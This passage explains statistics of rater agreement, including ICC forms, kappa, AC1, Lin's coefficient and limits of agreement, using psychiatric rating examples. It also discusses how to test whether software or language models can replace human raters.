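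A large offset between judges also explains most of the range of ICCs in Shrout and Fleiss's table. *Intraclass Correlation*, a textbook chapter that reprints the ratings, gives the four judges' average scores as 7.67, 2.5, 4.33 and 6.67. The judges ordered the targets fairly similarly, so ICC(3,1) is 0.71, but they used such different parts of the scale that ICC(2,1) is only 0.29.

How much an offset lowers agreement depends on how widely the scores spread. Stata's manual illustrates this with invented IQ scores for ten mothers and their children, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. Consistency is 0.71 however large the average gap between mothers and children. Agreement is 0.72 when the gap is 3 points, 0.62 when it is 9 and 0.49 when it is 15. (At 3 points agreement comes out slightly above consistency because the gap is smaller than chance alone would usually produce.)

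*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in real ratings. Four language models and three human experts with psychiatric training scored replies to people seeking mental health support. Most of the replies came from other language models. For empathy, GPT-4o reached a consistency of 0.835 with the experts but an absolute agreement of only 0.288. It scored 0.82 points higher than the experts on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' average empathy scores for the language models ranged only from 3.62 to 4.60, so the offset was nearly as large as the whole range.

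Even the ICC of 0.835 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89. Badawi and colleagues calculated it from nine averages, each taken over one model's scores in 1,000 conversations. Averaging removes most of the random error, so the ICC measures how well GPT-4o ranks models by their average empathy. GPT-4o's reliability for a single reply could be much lower.

### When an offset counts as error

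Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency between raters counts as reliability. John Bartko argued in 1976 that only agreement does. Shrout and Fleiss called this unwarranted as a general rule. If one judge does all the ratings in a study and the investigators want to correlate them with another variable, adding three points to every score would not change the correlation. An ICC that counts those three points as error would therefore overstate how much unreliable ratings weaken the correlation.

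Shrout and Fleiss seem right about this case, but it applies to fewer studies than the popularity of ICC(3,1) might suggest. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat human raters as the only ones of interest. The raters in a study nearly always come from a larger pool of possible raters, and even a stable team eventually changes members. Ten Hove and colleagues would still allow an ICC of consistency, but the choice between consistency and absolute agreement should depend on what the scores are for. Absolute agreement matters when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. Consistency is enough for comparing patients or groups, as long as the same raters score everyone.

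If one program scores every patient in a drug trial, a constant offset shifts the drug and placebo groups equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so consistency is the relevant figure. If the program's score decides who may enter the trial, agreement is the relevant figure, because an offset can change who qualifies, as it could for the patient whom the machine scored 18, two points too low.

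If the program scores patients at some hospitals and clinicians score them at others, some patients will look less ill merely because the program rated them. The offset is then an error even when the aim is only to compare patients. Ten Hove and colleagues count a share of the rater variance as error in such designs, and that share grows as fewer patients have raters in common. When no two patients share a rater, the consistency and agreement coefficients are equal.

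ICC(2,1) assumes that all raters are random draws from the same pool, so it does not fit a comparison of one clinician with one program, which is not a randomly chosen clinician. The result describes how well this pair agrees and is a poor guide to how well the program would agree with another clinician. Estimating that requires several clinicians. It also helps to report the program's offset in scale points, since researchers can subtract a constant offset.

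For intra-rater reliability, Koo and Li recommend absolute agreement in every case. If Dr Moss scores twenty recordings in January and gives each one three points less in June, his ICC for consistency could be perfect even though his standards have changed. An ICC for absolute agreement would show the change.

### One rater or the average of several

Averaging several raters' scores raises reliability, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. It gives the reliability $R_m$ of the average of $m$ raters from the reliability $R_1$ of one:

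$$R_m = \frac{m R_1}{1+(m-1)R_1}$$

If one clinician's score has an ICC of 0.60, the average of three clinicians has an ICC of 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. Turning the formula round gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability:

$$m = \frac{R_m(1-R_1)}{R_1(1-R_m)}$$

Averaging the ratings of six clinicians raises reliability from 0.60 to 0.90. Very unreliable raters would need far larger groups to reach 0.90, such as 44 raters when the ICC is 0.17, according to Stata's manual.

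An average-rater ICC can therefore be high even when individual raters are unreliable. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The investigator correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of all 30 observers, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 (0.23 by the Spearman-Brown formula). Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both reliabilities whenever the analysis uses averaged ratings but the conclusions concern individual raters.

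The same confusion can make a human benchmark unfair to a machine. Suppose a panel of three clinicians has an average-rater ICC of 0.82 and a machine has a single-rater ICC of 0.75. The machine looks worse, but the clinicians' single-rater ICC is only 0.60. The right comparison is 0.60 if the clinic would otherwise rely on one clinician, and 0.82 if it would otherwise convene the panel.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Ten Hove and colleagues warn against calculating an ICC from scores that raters adjusted after discussion, because those scores no longer show how well two raters agree when they work alone.

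### The same errors in a narrower group

An ICC can also be written as one minus the error's share of the total variance:

$$ICC = 1 - \frac{\sigma_{error}^2}{\sigma_{total}^2}$$

Suppose a rater's errors have a variance of 9.8, which makes the typical error about three points. In a clinic where the scores have a standard deviation of 7, the total variance is 49 and the ICC is 1 − 9.8/49, or 0.80. In a group where the standard deviation is 4, the total variance is 16 and the ICC is only 1 − 9.8/16, or 0.39, even though the rater is just as accurate.

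Statisticians call this restriction of range. Entry criteria in drug trials cause it by excluding people with mild symptoms, as they did at the screening visits in Targum and Catania's trials.

The stricter the criteria, the further the ICC falls. Suppose true scores in the clinic follow a bell curve, and the trial admits only patients whose true score is above the average. The true variance then drops from 39.2 to about 14.2, and the ICC from 0.80 to 0.59. Also excluding the most severely ill patients would lower the ICC further.

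If the error variance is the same in two groups, A and B, an ICC from one can be converted into the ICC to expect in the other:

$$ICC_B = 1 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_B^2}\,(1-ICC_A)$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the total variances of the scores in each group. The formula is approximate because the size of the errors may vary with severity. For example, raters have little room to disagree about a healthy person, since no score can go below zero.

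This matters when researchers test a machine and clinicians on different people. Suppose a machine reaches an ICC of 0.90 in a mixture of healthy volunteers and hospital patients whose scores have a standard deviation of 12. Its error variance is 144 × 0.10, or 14.4. Clinicians in a trial reach an ICC of 0.75, but their patients' scores have a standard deviation of 5, so their error variance is 25 × 0.25, or about 6.3. The machine has more than twice the clinicians' error variance despite its higher ICC. A study can avoid the problem by having the machine and the clinicians score the same patients.

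### How many patients a study needs

The ICC from one study is an estimate that would differ in another sample of patients. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true ICC in 95% of repeated studies. For ICC(3,1) with two raters, the calculation starts from the ratio BMS/EMS. Dividing this ratio by a critical value from the F distribution, which is used to compare variances, gives a low ratio, and multiplying it by the same value gives a high one. Substituting each result for $F$ in $(F-1)/(F+1)$ gives the lower and upper limits of the interval.

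If the estimate is 0.80, the ratio is 9. With 30 patients the critical value is 2.10, so the low and high ratios are 4.3 and 18.9, and the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.90. The critical value shrinks as the number of patients grows:

| Patients scored by both raters | 95% confidence interval around an ICC(3,1) of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

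Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied patients and three raters as a rule of thumb. That is enough to tell good raters from very bad ones. But if a study of 30 patients estimated a machine's reliability at 0.80, it could not show whether the machine falls short of a human benchmark of 0.85, because the confidence interval would include values both well below 0.85 and above it.

For absolute agreement, the number of raters matters as much as the number of patients, because the study must also estimate how much offsets vary between raters. Two raters provide only one difference for that estimate. Scoring a thousand more patients would give a very precise estimate of the gap between Dr Lee and Dr Moss, but little information about the gap between two other clinicians. Ten Hove and colleagues also recommend at least three raters for an accurate estimate. In Shrout and Fleiss's table, with four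 judges but only six targets, the interval around the ICC(2,1) of 0.29 runs from 0.02 to 0.76.

### What counts as a good ICC

Researchers often translate an ICC into a word. Two sets of labels are especially common, one from Domenic Cicchetti in 1994 and the other from Koo and Li:

| ICC | Cicchetti | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | Fair | Poor |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | Fair | Moderate |
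| 0.60 to 0.74 | Good | Moderate |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Excellent | Good |
| Above 0.90 | Excellent | Excellent |

An ICC of 0.80 is therefore excellent by Cicchetti's cut-offs but only good by Koo and Li's. Researchers sometimes confuse the two sets. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports a single-rater ICC of 0.751 and calls it good. It cites Koo and Li for its labels but lists Cicchetti's cut-offs, by which 0.751 would be excellent. It also reports an average-rater ICC of 0.99 for the same ratings, which is excellent by both sets.

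Other papers use different cut-offs. *Reliability of the test of gross motor development*, which reviews studies of a children's movement skills test, counts an ICC above 0.70 as adequate in general but accepts 0.60 for single skills. It also uses Koo and Li's bands. *Reliability of Diagnosis and Clinical Efficacy of Cranial Osteopathy* uses Joseph Fleiss's threshold of 0.75 for excellent reliability. Its authors chose this threshold because they thought it strict and wanted a strict test for a therapy with a disputed basis.

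Little evidence supports these boundaries. Koo and Li took theirs from a textbook and acknowledge no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. They offer no calculation showing that decisions become safe at 0.75 or 0.90. The bands are conventions that readers can use to discuss results, but not to decide whether a rater is good enough.

Koo and Li add a useful safeguard by labelling the whole confidence interval instead of the estimate. An ICC of 0.80 from two raters and 30 patients, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.90, would then count as "moderate to good", whereas the estimate alone would count as "good".

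Even a label for the whole interval does not account for how widely the patients' scores vary. By Koo and Li's bands, Targum and Catania's raters would go from moderate at screening to excellent at the final visit. The labels also do not reflect what the scores are for, and Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is high enough should depend on the intended use. The machine that scored everyone four points lower had an ICC(2,1) of 0.83, and it would get the same label whether its scores were used to compare two groups or to admit patients to a trial.

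## Concordance, kappa and limits of agreement

"Concordance" has at least three meanings in studies of raters. It can mean percentage agreement, the share of ratings on which two raters give exactly the same score. In Hafkenscheid's 1993 study of the BPRS, it meant the share of item ratings that differed by at most one point, and *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) applies that definition to a language model. It can also mean a coefficient that Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, which behaves much like an ICC. A concordance of 0.90 would be impressive for Lin's coefficient, but two raters can easily score within one point of each other 90% of the time even if their ratings don't measure symptom severity.

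### High agreement without any judgement

Suppose a careful clinician gives 80% of patients a 1 (symptom absent) on a BPRS item, 10% a 2, and 10% a 3 or higher. A second rater who gives everyone a 1 without reading the transcripts will agree exactly with the clinician on 80% of patients and come within one point on 90%, even though the second rater's scores do not distinguish between patients at all.

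Even random scores will usually agree within one point on such an item. Suppose Dr Moss draws his scores from a hat in which 80% of the slips are marked 1, 10% are marked 2 and 10% are marked 3. If Dr Lee's scores have the same mix, the two will be within one point for 84% of patients. Only a 1 paired with a 3 puts them further apart, and that happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 16% of the time.

A tolerance of one point also hides small errors that all go in the same direction. If Dr Moss scores each of Anna's ten MADRS items one point lower than Dr Lee does, their within-one-point concordance is perfect, but their totals differ by ten points. Concordance can also rise while reliability falls. When Chen and colleagues' model scored free-form interviews instead of semi-structured ones, its median concordance with clinicians was higher (0.88 against 0.84) but its ICC was much lower (0.42 against 0.73).

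### Kappa and weighted kappa

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the raters agree. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them without regard to the patient. For the rater who always answers 1, both shares are 0.8, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every patient and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

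Ordinary kappa penalises a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 2 as much as one between 1 and 7. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) illustrates this with two neurologists who sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg into four diagnostic classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of patients, but the same or a neighbouring class for 86%. Chance would produce 65% agreement when neighbouring classes count. Calculated from the published counts, kappa is 0.21 for exact agreement and 0.60 for agreement within one class. Researchers who report within-one-point concordance could correct it for chance in the same way.

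Another common penalty is the square of the difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. This quadratic version of kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed average squared difference to the average expected by chance. For the Winnipeg patients it is 0.52.

### Lin's coefficient and its link to the ICC

If one rater's scores are plotted against another's, perfect agreement puts every point on the 45-degree line through the origin. Lawrence Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a coefficient for how closely the points follow that line. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives the formula:

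$$\rho_c=\frac{2\sigma_{XY}}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2+(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2}$$

The covariance $\sigma_{XY}$ measures how much the two raters' scores vary together, $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are the variances of their scores, and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are their averages. If one rater scores higher on average than the other, the difference enlarges the denominator and lowers the coefficient.

The Pearson correlation ignores offsets because it has no term for the difference between the raters' means. It measures only how closely the points follow a rising straight line. The machine that scored each of five patients four points lower than the clinician did has a Pearson correlation of 1.00 but a Lin's coefficient of 80/(40 + 40 + 16), or 0.83. A machine that halved each of the clinician's scores would also have a correlation of 1.00, but its Lin's coefficient would be 0.31.

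VSNi, a statistical software company, shows that Lin's coefficient equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by a correction factor. The factor is 1 when the raters' scores have the same average and spread, and smaller otherwise. Reporting the two parts separately shows whether raters disagree because of scatter, which is hard to remove, or because one of them uses the scale differently, which researchers can often correct.

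Lin's coefficient also explains when weighted kappa equals ICC. As NCSS's *Lin’s Concordance Correlation Coefficient* sets out, the average squared difference between two raters is

$$E[(X-Y)^2]=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2+(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2-2\sigma_{XY}$$

If the raters scored independently, their covariance would be zero and the last term would vanish. Quadratic kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed mean squared difference to the value expected under independence, which simplifies to Lin's formula. With two raters and many patients, both coefficients are almost identical to ICC(2,1), the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen published the equivalence of weighted kappa and the ICC in 1973. The equivalence does not hold for other weights, or for a consistency ICC if one rater scores systematically higher than the other.

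### Why kappa falls when a symptom is rare

Suppose Dr Lee and Dr Moss judge whether each of 100 patients has a symptom. They agree on 90 patients, and each doctor alone finds the symptom in five of the other ten. Kappa still depends heavily on how common the symptom is. The last column shows AC1, the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa.

| Symptom | Both say present | Only one says present | Both say absent | Kappa | AC1 |
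|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rare | 2 | 10 | 88 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Each doctor found the rare symptom in only 7% of patients, so they would agree on 87% of patients by chance, barely less than the 90% on which they did agree. Both doctors found the symptom in two of the 12 patients in whom at least one of them found it.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They used a language model to mark symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, as present or absent in written texts. In a validation study with speech-language pathologists, one symptom had a kappa of 0.115 and an AC1 of 0.793, while another had nearly equal values of 0.467 and 0.469.

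If the raters in each comparison marked the symptom equally often, these figures imply that they marked the first symptom in about 11% of texts and agreed on 83%. They marked the second in about half the texts and agreed on 73%. The first symptom therefore had higher raw agreement despite its much lower kappa. But when one rater marked the first symptom, the other did so only about one time in five.

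### The dispute over AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa subtracts too much when a trait is very rare or very common. Raters guess only when they are unsure, so only those guesses should produce chance agreement. Gwet assumes that a guess is like the toss of a fair coin, which leads to agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings split between "present" and "absent". The result is

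$$AC1=\frac{p_o-2\pi(1-\pi)}{1-2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of "present" ratings, averaged over the two raters. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time, both for patients who have the symptom and for those who do not, and make their errors independently. They will agree on 90.5% of patients however common the symptom is. By Gwet's formulas, kappa is 0.81 if half the patients have the symptom and only 0.25 if 2% do, although the raters are just as accurate. AC1 is 0.81 and 0.89.

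Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, also prefer AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. They compared the two statistics on interviews for personality disorders in Thailand. AC1 stayed close to the percentage agreement, whereas kappa ranged from 0 to 1. In one comparison, one rater found dependent personality disorder in one of ten patients and the other found it in none, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89.

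The figure of 0.89 does not seem to be the better answer here. The raters agreed that nine patients did not have the disorder, but nothing in the data suggests that they could agree on who did. Gwet's own example has the same weakness. Two raters agreed on 118 of 125 participants, and Gwet expects their reliability to be high. However, one rater called two participants negative and the other called five negative, with no overlap.

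Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object to the term AC1 subtracts for chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$. If two raters use "present" equally often and rate independently, this is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore subtracts less as a symptom becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. For the rater who always answers 1 on the BPRS item, AC1 is 0.76 when the ratings are reduced to present or absent. Vach and Gerke give a worse case, in which two raters each call 90% of patients positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those rates. AC1 is again 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

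Vach and Gerke have the stronger case when software is compared with clinicians, because the software has to find the symptom in the same patients as the clinicians do. Gwet is right that a low kappa does not prove that raters are careless, but their ratings do become less informative when the symptom is rare. If 2% of patients have the symptom and a rater is right 95% of the time, only 28% of the patients the rater marks as having it actually do. The ICC falls for much the same reason when patients are very similar.

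Kappa for a rare symptom is also imprecise. In the rare-symptom example, changing two of Dr Moss's 100 ratings could raise kappa from 0.23 to 0.39. Studies need enough patients with the symptom and should publish the counts used to calculate kappa.

Kappa can also be higher when raters have different thresholds, a second paradox that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. Suppose Dr Lee finds a symptom in 60 of 100 patients, Dr Moss finds it in 70, and their ratings match for 60 patients. Kappa is 0.13. If Dr Moss finds it in only 30 and their ratings still match for 60, kappa rises to 0.26. Researchers should therefore report how often each rater found the symptom.

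Averaging kappa over many symptoms is also a problem when some of them never occur, because kappa is then undefined. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, compared a language model with speech-language pathologists on 19 aphasia symptoms in 82 texts. Their simple average counted the symptoms that never occurred as perfect agreement.

| Way of averaging | Kappa between humans | Kappa between model and human consensus |
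|---|---|---|
| All symptoms equally | 0.061 | 0.794 |
| Only symptoms that occurred | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| Weighted by how often each symptom occurred | 0.286 | 0.255 |

The model looks far better than the pathologists by the first method and slightly worse by the last, which Roll and colleagues sensibly preferred. Even the last method gives the model an advantage, because they compared the model with a majority vote but compared the pathologists with one another.

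### Labels for kappa

Landis and Koch called a kappa below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them for discussing their multiple sclerosis example, but many researchers now use them as general standards. Wongpakaran and colleagues also applied them to AC1. Vach and Gerke reject this use because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same ratings.

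The labels are especially hard to defend when different coefficients measure the same thing. Suppose a large study of two raters gets 0.83 for quadratic kappa, ICC(2,1) and Lin's coefficient. The kappa is almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale, and the ICC is good on Koo and Li's. On a scale for Lin's coefficient that MedCalc reproduces from a 2005 report by McBride, anything below 0.90 is poor. Liljequist and colleagues take the view that the ICC value needed depends on the use, and University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* takes the same view of kappa.

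### Limits of agreement

A clinician who reads that two raters have an ICC of 0.83 still does not know how many points apart their scores are likely to be. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland proposed a more direct method in 1983. Subtract one rater's score from the other's for every patient, then take the average difference $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences. The limits of agreement are

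$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s_d$$

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. Suppose a program scores the MADRS four points lower than Dr Lee on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of three points. The limits are about −9.9 and +1.9, so the program will usually score a patient between about ten points lower and two points higher than she does. Correcting for the average four-point difference would centre the limits on zero but leave them just as wide.

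Unlike an ICC, these limits can stay about the same when patients become more varied. If the site and remote raters in Targum and Catania's trials made errors of similar size, their standard errors of measurement imply limits of about 7.2 points either side of the average difference at screening and 6.1 at the final visit. The ICC was far higher at the final visit. Even with an "excellent" ICC, a patient who scores 22 with one rater could therefore score 16 or 28 with another.

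Santi, Biswal and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Depression Rating Scales*, used the method to compare two scales instead of two raters. They scored 96 patients on both the HAM-D and the MADRS during a drug trial. The correlation was 0.81 before treatment and 0.91 after 16 weeks, but MADRS scores were 4.78 points higher on average. They report a range of 2.61 to 6.95 around that average as a confidence interval. Given how little the scores varied, that range is much too wide for a confidence interval and is probably the limits of agreement.

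The gap between the scales also shrank as patients improved, from 5.7 points at the start to 3.8 at the end. A single pair of limits of agreement assumes a constant offset, so it can mislead when the offset changes with severity. Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores shows this pattern.

Limits of agreement also do not show whether a rater can tell patients apart. Baseline HAM-D scores in Santi and colleagues' trial had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of only 1.5. A program that gave every patient a 30 would therefore have narrow limits, about three points either way.

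For total scores, a study should therefore report an ICC for absolute agreement, the offset, the limits of agreement and the standard deviation of the patients' scores. For single symptoms, it should report kappa or weighted kappa and how often each rater gave each score.

| Statistic | What it ignores | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Chance agreement and the size of disagreements | Kappa and the counts for each score |
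| Within-one-point concordance | Chance agreement and all one-point differences | Exact agreement, weighted kappa and the offset |
| Pearson correlation | Offsets and differences in how widely raters spread their scores | Lin's coefficient or an ICC for absolute agreement, and the offset |
| Unweighted kappa | The size of disagreements | Percentage agreement and the counts for each score |
| Quadratic kappa or Lin's coefficient | Whether disagreement comes from an offset or from scatter | The offset, the limits of agreement and the spread of patients' scores |
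| AC1 | Whether raters find a rare symptom in the same patients | Kappa and the counts for each score |
| Limits of agreement | How much patients differ from one another | An ICC and the spread of patients' scores |

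## The case for requiring a machine to match human raters

Suppose a company running a drug trial wants software to score recordings of MADRS interviews. There is no blood test to check the scores against. The company currently accepts one rater's score for a patient, although another rater might have scored the same patient five points lower. If the software replaced one of the raters and agreed with the others as well as that rater did, it would meet the standard the company already applies to people.

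*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for language models that replace annotators, the people who label texts, images or recordings for researchers. Where no independent truth exists, researchers judge human labels by how well separate annotators agree, so they should judge a model's labels the same way. A model's agreement rate means little without a human rate for comparison. For example, software that matches the majority of a panel for 70% of patients may be doing well, because a trained clinician might match it for only 68%.

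Software's lower cost strengthens the argument. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a model should be as good as human annotators or better, once researchers allow for how much cheaper and faster it is. A clinic that rejects software for being only as reliable as its staff still has to rely on its staff, and it loses a cheap second score for every interview. Existing practice is hardly strict, since fewer than one in twenty antidepressant trials reported how well their raters agreed.

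The true-score model makes the argument more exact. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, use the formula

$$\text{Cor}(M,T)=\frac{\text{Cor}(M,H)}{\sqrt{\text{Cor}(H_1,H_2)}}$$

Suppose clinicians' scores correlate 0.80 with one another, and a machine's scores also correlate 0.80 with a clinician's. If the true score is the average over endlessly many human ratings, the machine's correlation with it is 0.80/√0.80, or 0.89. A single clinician's correlation with the true score is √0.80, which is also 0.89. A machine that matches human agreement therefore follows the average clinical judgement as closely as one clinician does.

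The formula assumes that the machine's errors are unrelated to those of the particular clinicians in the study. It also takes the average human judgement as the target, including any mistake that all clinicians share.

### The precedent of essay scoring

Testing companies had to decide earlier when software could score students' written answers. Many of them use limits from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, set the limits out:

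- Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The average machine and human scores should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

If two human readers reach a kappa of 0.80 and the machine reaches 0.60 with a human, the drop of 0.20 is too large.

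Only the second limit requires the machine to match people; the 0.70 limit is a fixed minimum. Casabianca and colleagues explain that at a correlation of 0.70, the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variance in scores (0.7² is 0.49) and error accounts for the rest. Half has no special significance, and Liu and colleagues call the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary". A fixed minimum is still useful because it stops a machine from passing merely by matching readers who barely agree with each other.

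The permitted drop of 0.10 is larger than it sounds. If two readers correlate 0.80 with each other and the machine correlates 0.70 with a reader, then by the formula the machine correlates 0.78 with the true score. The machine then accounts for 61% of the variance in true scores, compared with 80% for a single reader.

The third limit excludes machines with large offsets, which can occur even when agreement is high. The machine that scored five patients four points lower than a clinician had an agreement of 0.83, well above 0.70, but its offset was 0.63 standard deviations, about four times the limit.

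The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) shows these limits in use on 9.7 million answers to state reading and writing tests. For most scores, the agency's contractor also required that the rate of exact agreement between machine and human be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between humans. Every question met the criteria on a random sample of answers.

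Even so, human readers gave the final score for about 28% of the answers. These were a random tenth, answers that the software flagged as unusual, and answers on which it had low confidence. The software agreed poorly with people on the low-confidence answers, so those needed a human even though average agreement was good. The precedent therefore supports sharing the work between software and people more than it supports replacing people entirely. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for software that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. They treated agreement as one of five kinds of evidence, along with the software's fit to the test's purpose, its relation to independent measures, its performance across tasks, and its consequences for different groups.

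Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, disputes a widely publicised 2012 study that claimed essay-scoring software was as accurate as human readers. He objects that the study never defined the writing ability it was meant to measure, and that half the samples were single paragraphs instead of essays. The first objection is weaker against software that rates the MADRS, because that scale names ten symptoms and describes what most of the scores mean.

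### Testing for non-inferiority

To show that software matches clinicians, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the software is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The software passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Finding no significant difference between software and clinicians is not enough, because a small study will miss most differences.

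Omar and colleagues apply this to agreement. Their test needs a machine rating and at least three human ratings for every patient, but different people can rate different patients. A computer then repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a random sample of patients, allowing repeats, and three human ratings for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the human ratings, $R_h$. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters.
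3. Replace one randomly chosen human rating for each patient with the machine's rating, and calculate the agreement again. This is $R_m$.
4. Calculate $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the margin.

The hypothesis to reject is that $R_m+\varepsilon\le R_h$. The machine passes if more than about 95% of the results in step 4 are above zero. For panels of three, Omar and colleagues set the margin at a tenth of the human disagreement:

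$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

If the clinicians' agreement is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel's agreement must be convincingly above 0.67.

This margin applies to the whole panel, but only two of the three pairs of raters in a mixed panel include the machine. Agreement between the machine and a single human can therefore fall by one and a half times the margin if the expected chance agreement barely changes. The table compares this result with Williamson and colleagues' limits on agreement.

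| Agreement between humans | Minimum between machine and human, Omar and colleagues | Minimum between machine and human, Williamson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Omar and colleagues' test is stricter than Williamson and colleagues' fixed minimum when human raters agree well, but far more lenient when they agree poorly. With poor agreement, the fixed minimum may be impossible to meet. If humans correlate only 0.30 with one another, even a machine that always gave the true score would correlate only 0.55 with any one of them.

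Omar and colleagues checked their test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the machines that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better machines.

They also ran the test on a set of photographs with known labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement with people can stand in for accuracy, at least where people are usually right. It is weaker support for symptom ratings, where nobody knows how often clinicians are right.

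Models also often fail the test. In 201 pairings of 18 models with 20 datasets, none of which used a psychiatric rating scale, the models passed 71 times. The number rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five ways of instructing it, but this gave the models several chances to pass.

### Interchangeability

Radiologists face a similar problem when a faster scan might replace a standard one and surgery cannot reveal which was right. Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014) write in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests* that a test added to the existing one should improve on the existing test alone, while a replacement should perform no worse. Two tests are interchangeable if doctors can switch between them without affecting individual patients' diagnoses.

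*How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) describes how to test this. Researchers first measure how well different readers agree when they use the current method. They then measure how well the new method agrees with the current one, and compare the two results. They must define agreement and the largest tolerable difference beforehand, and include enough patients to detect that difference.

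For scores in points, the comparison can use squared differences:

$$\gamma = E[(M-H)^2]-E[(H-H')^2]$$

Here $M$ is the machine's score for a patient, and $H$ and $H'$ are two clinicians' scores for the same patient. The null hypothesis is that $\gamma$ is at least the chosen margin. The machine passes if the upper confidence limit for $\gamma$ is below that margin.

Suppose each clinician's MADRS total has a typical random error of 2.5 points, and no clinician consistently scores too high or too low. The average squared difference between two clinicians is then 2 × 2.5², or 12.5. If a machine has the same random error but consistently scores four points too low, its average squared difference from a clinician is 12.5 + 16, or 28.5. Replacing Dr Lee with this machine would therefore change Anna's score more, on average, than replacing Dr Lee with another clinician. If the researchers added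 four points to every machine score, $\gamma$ would fall to zero.

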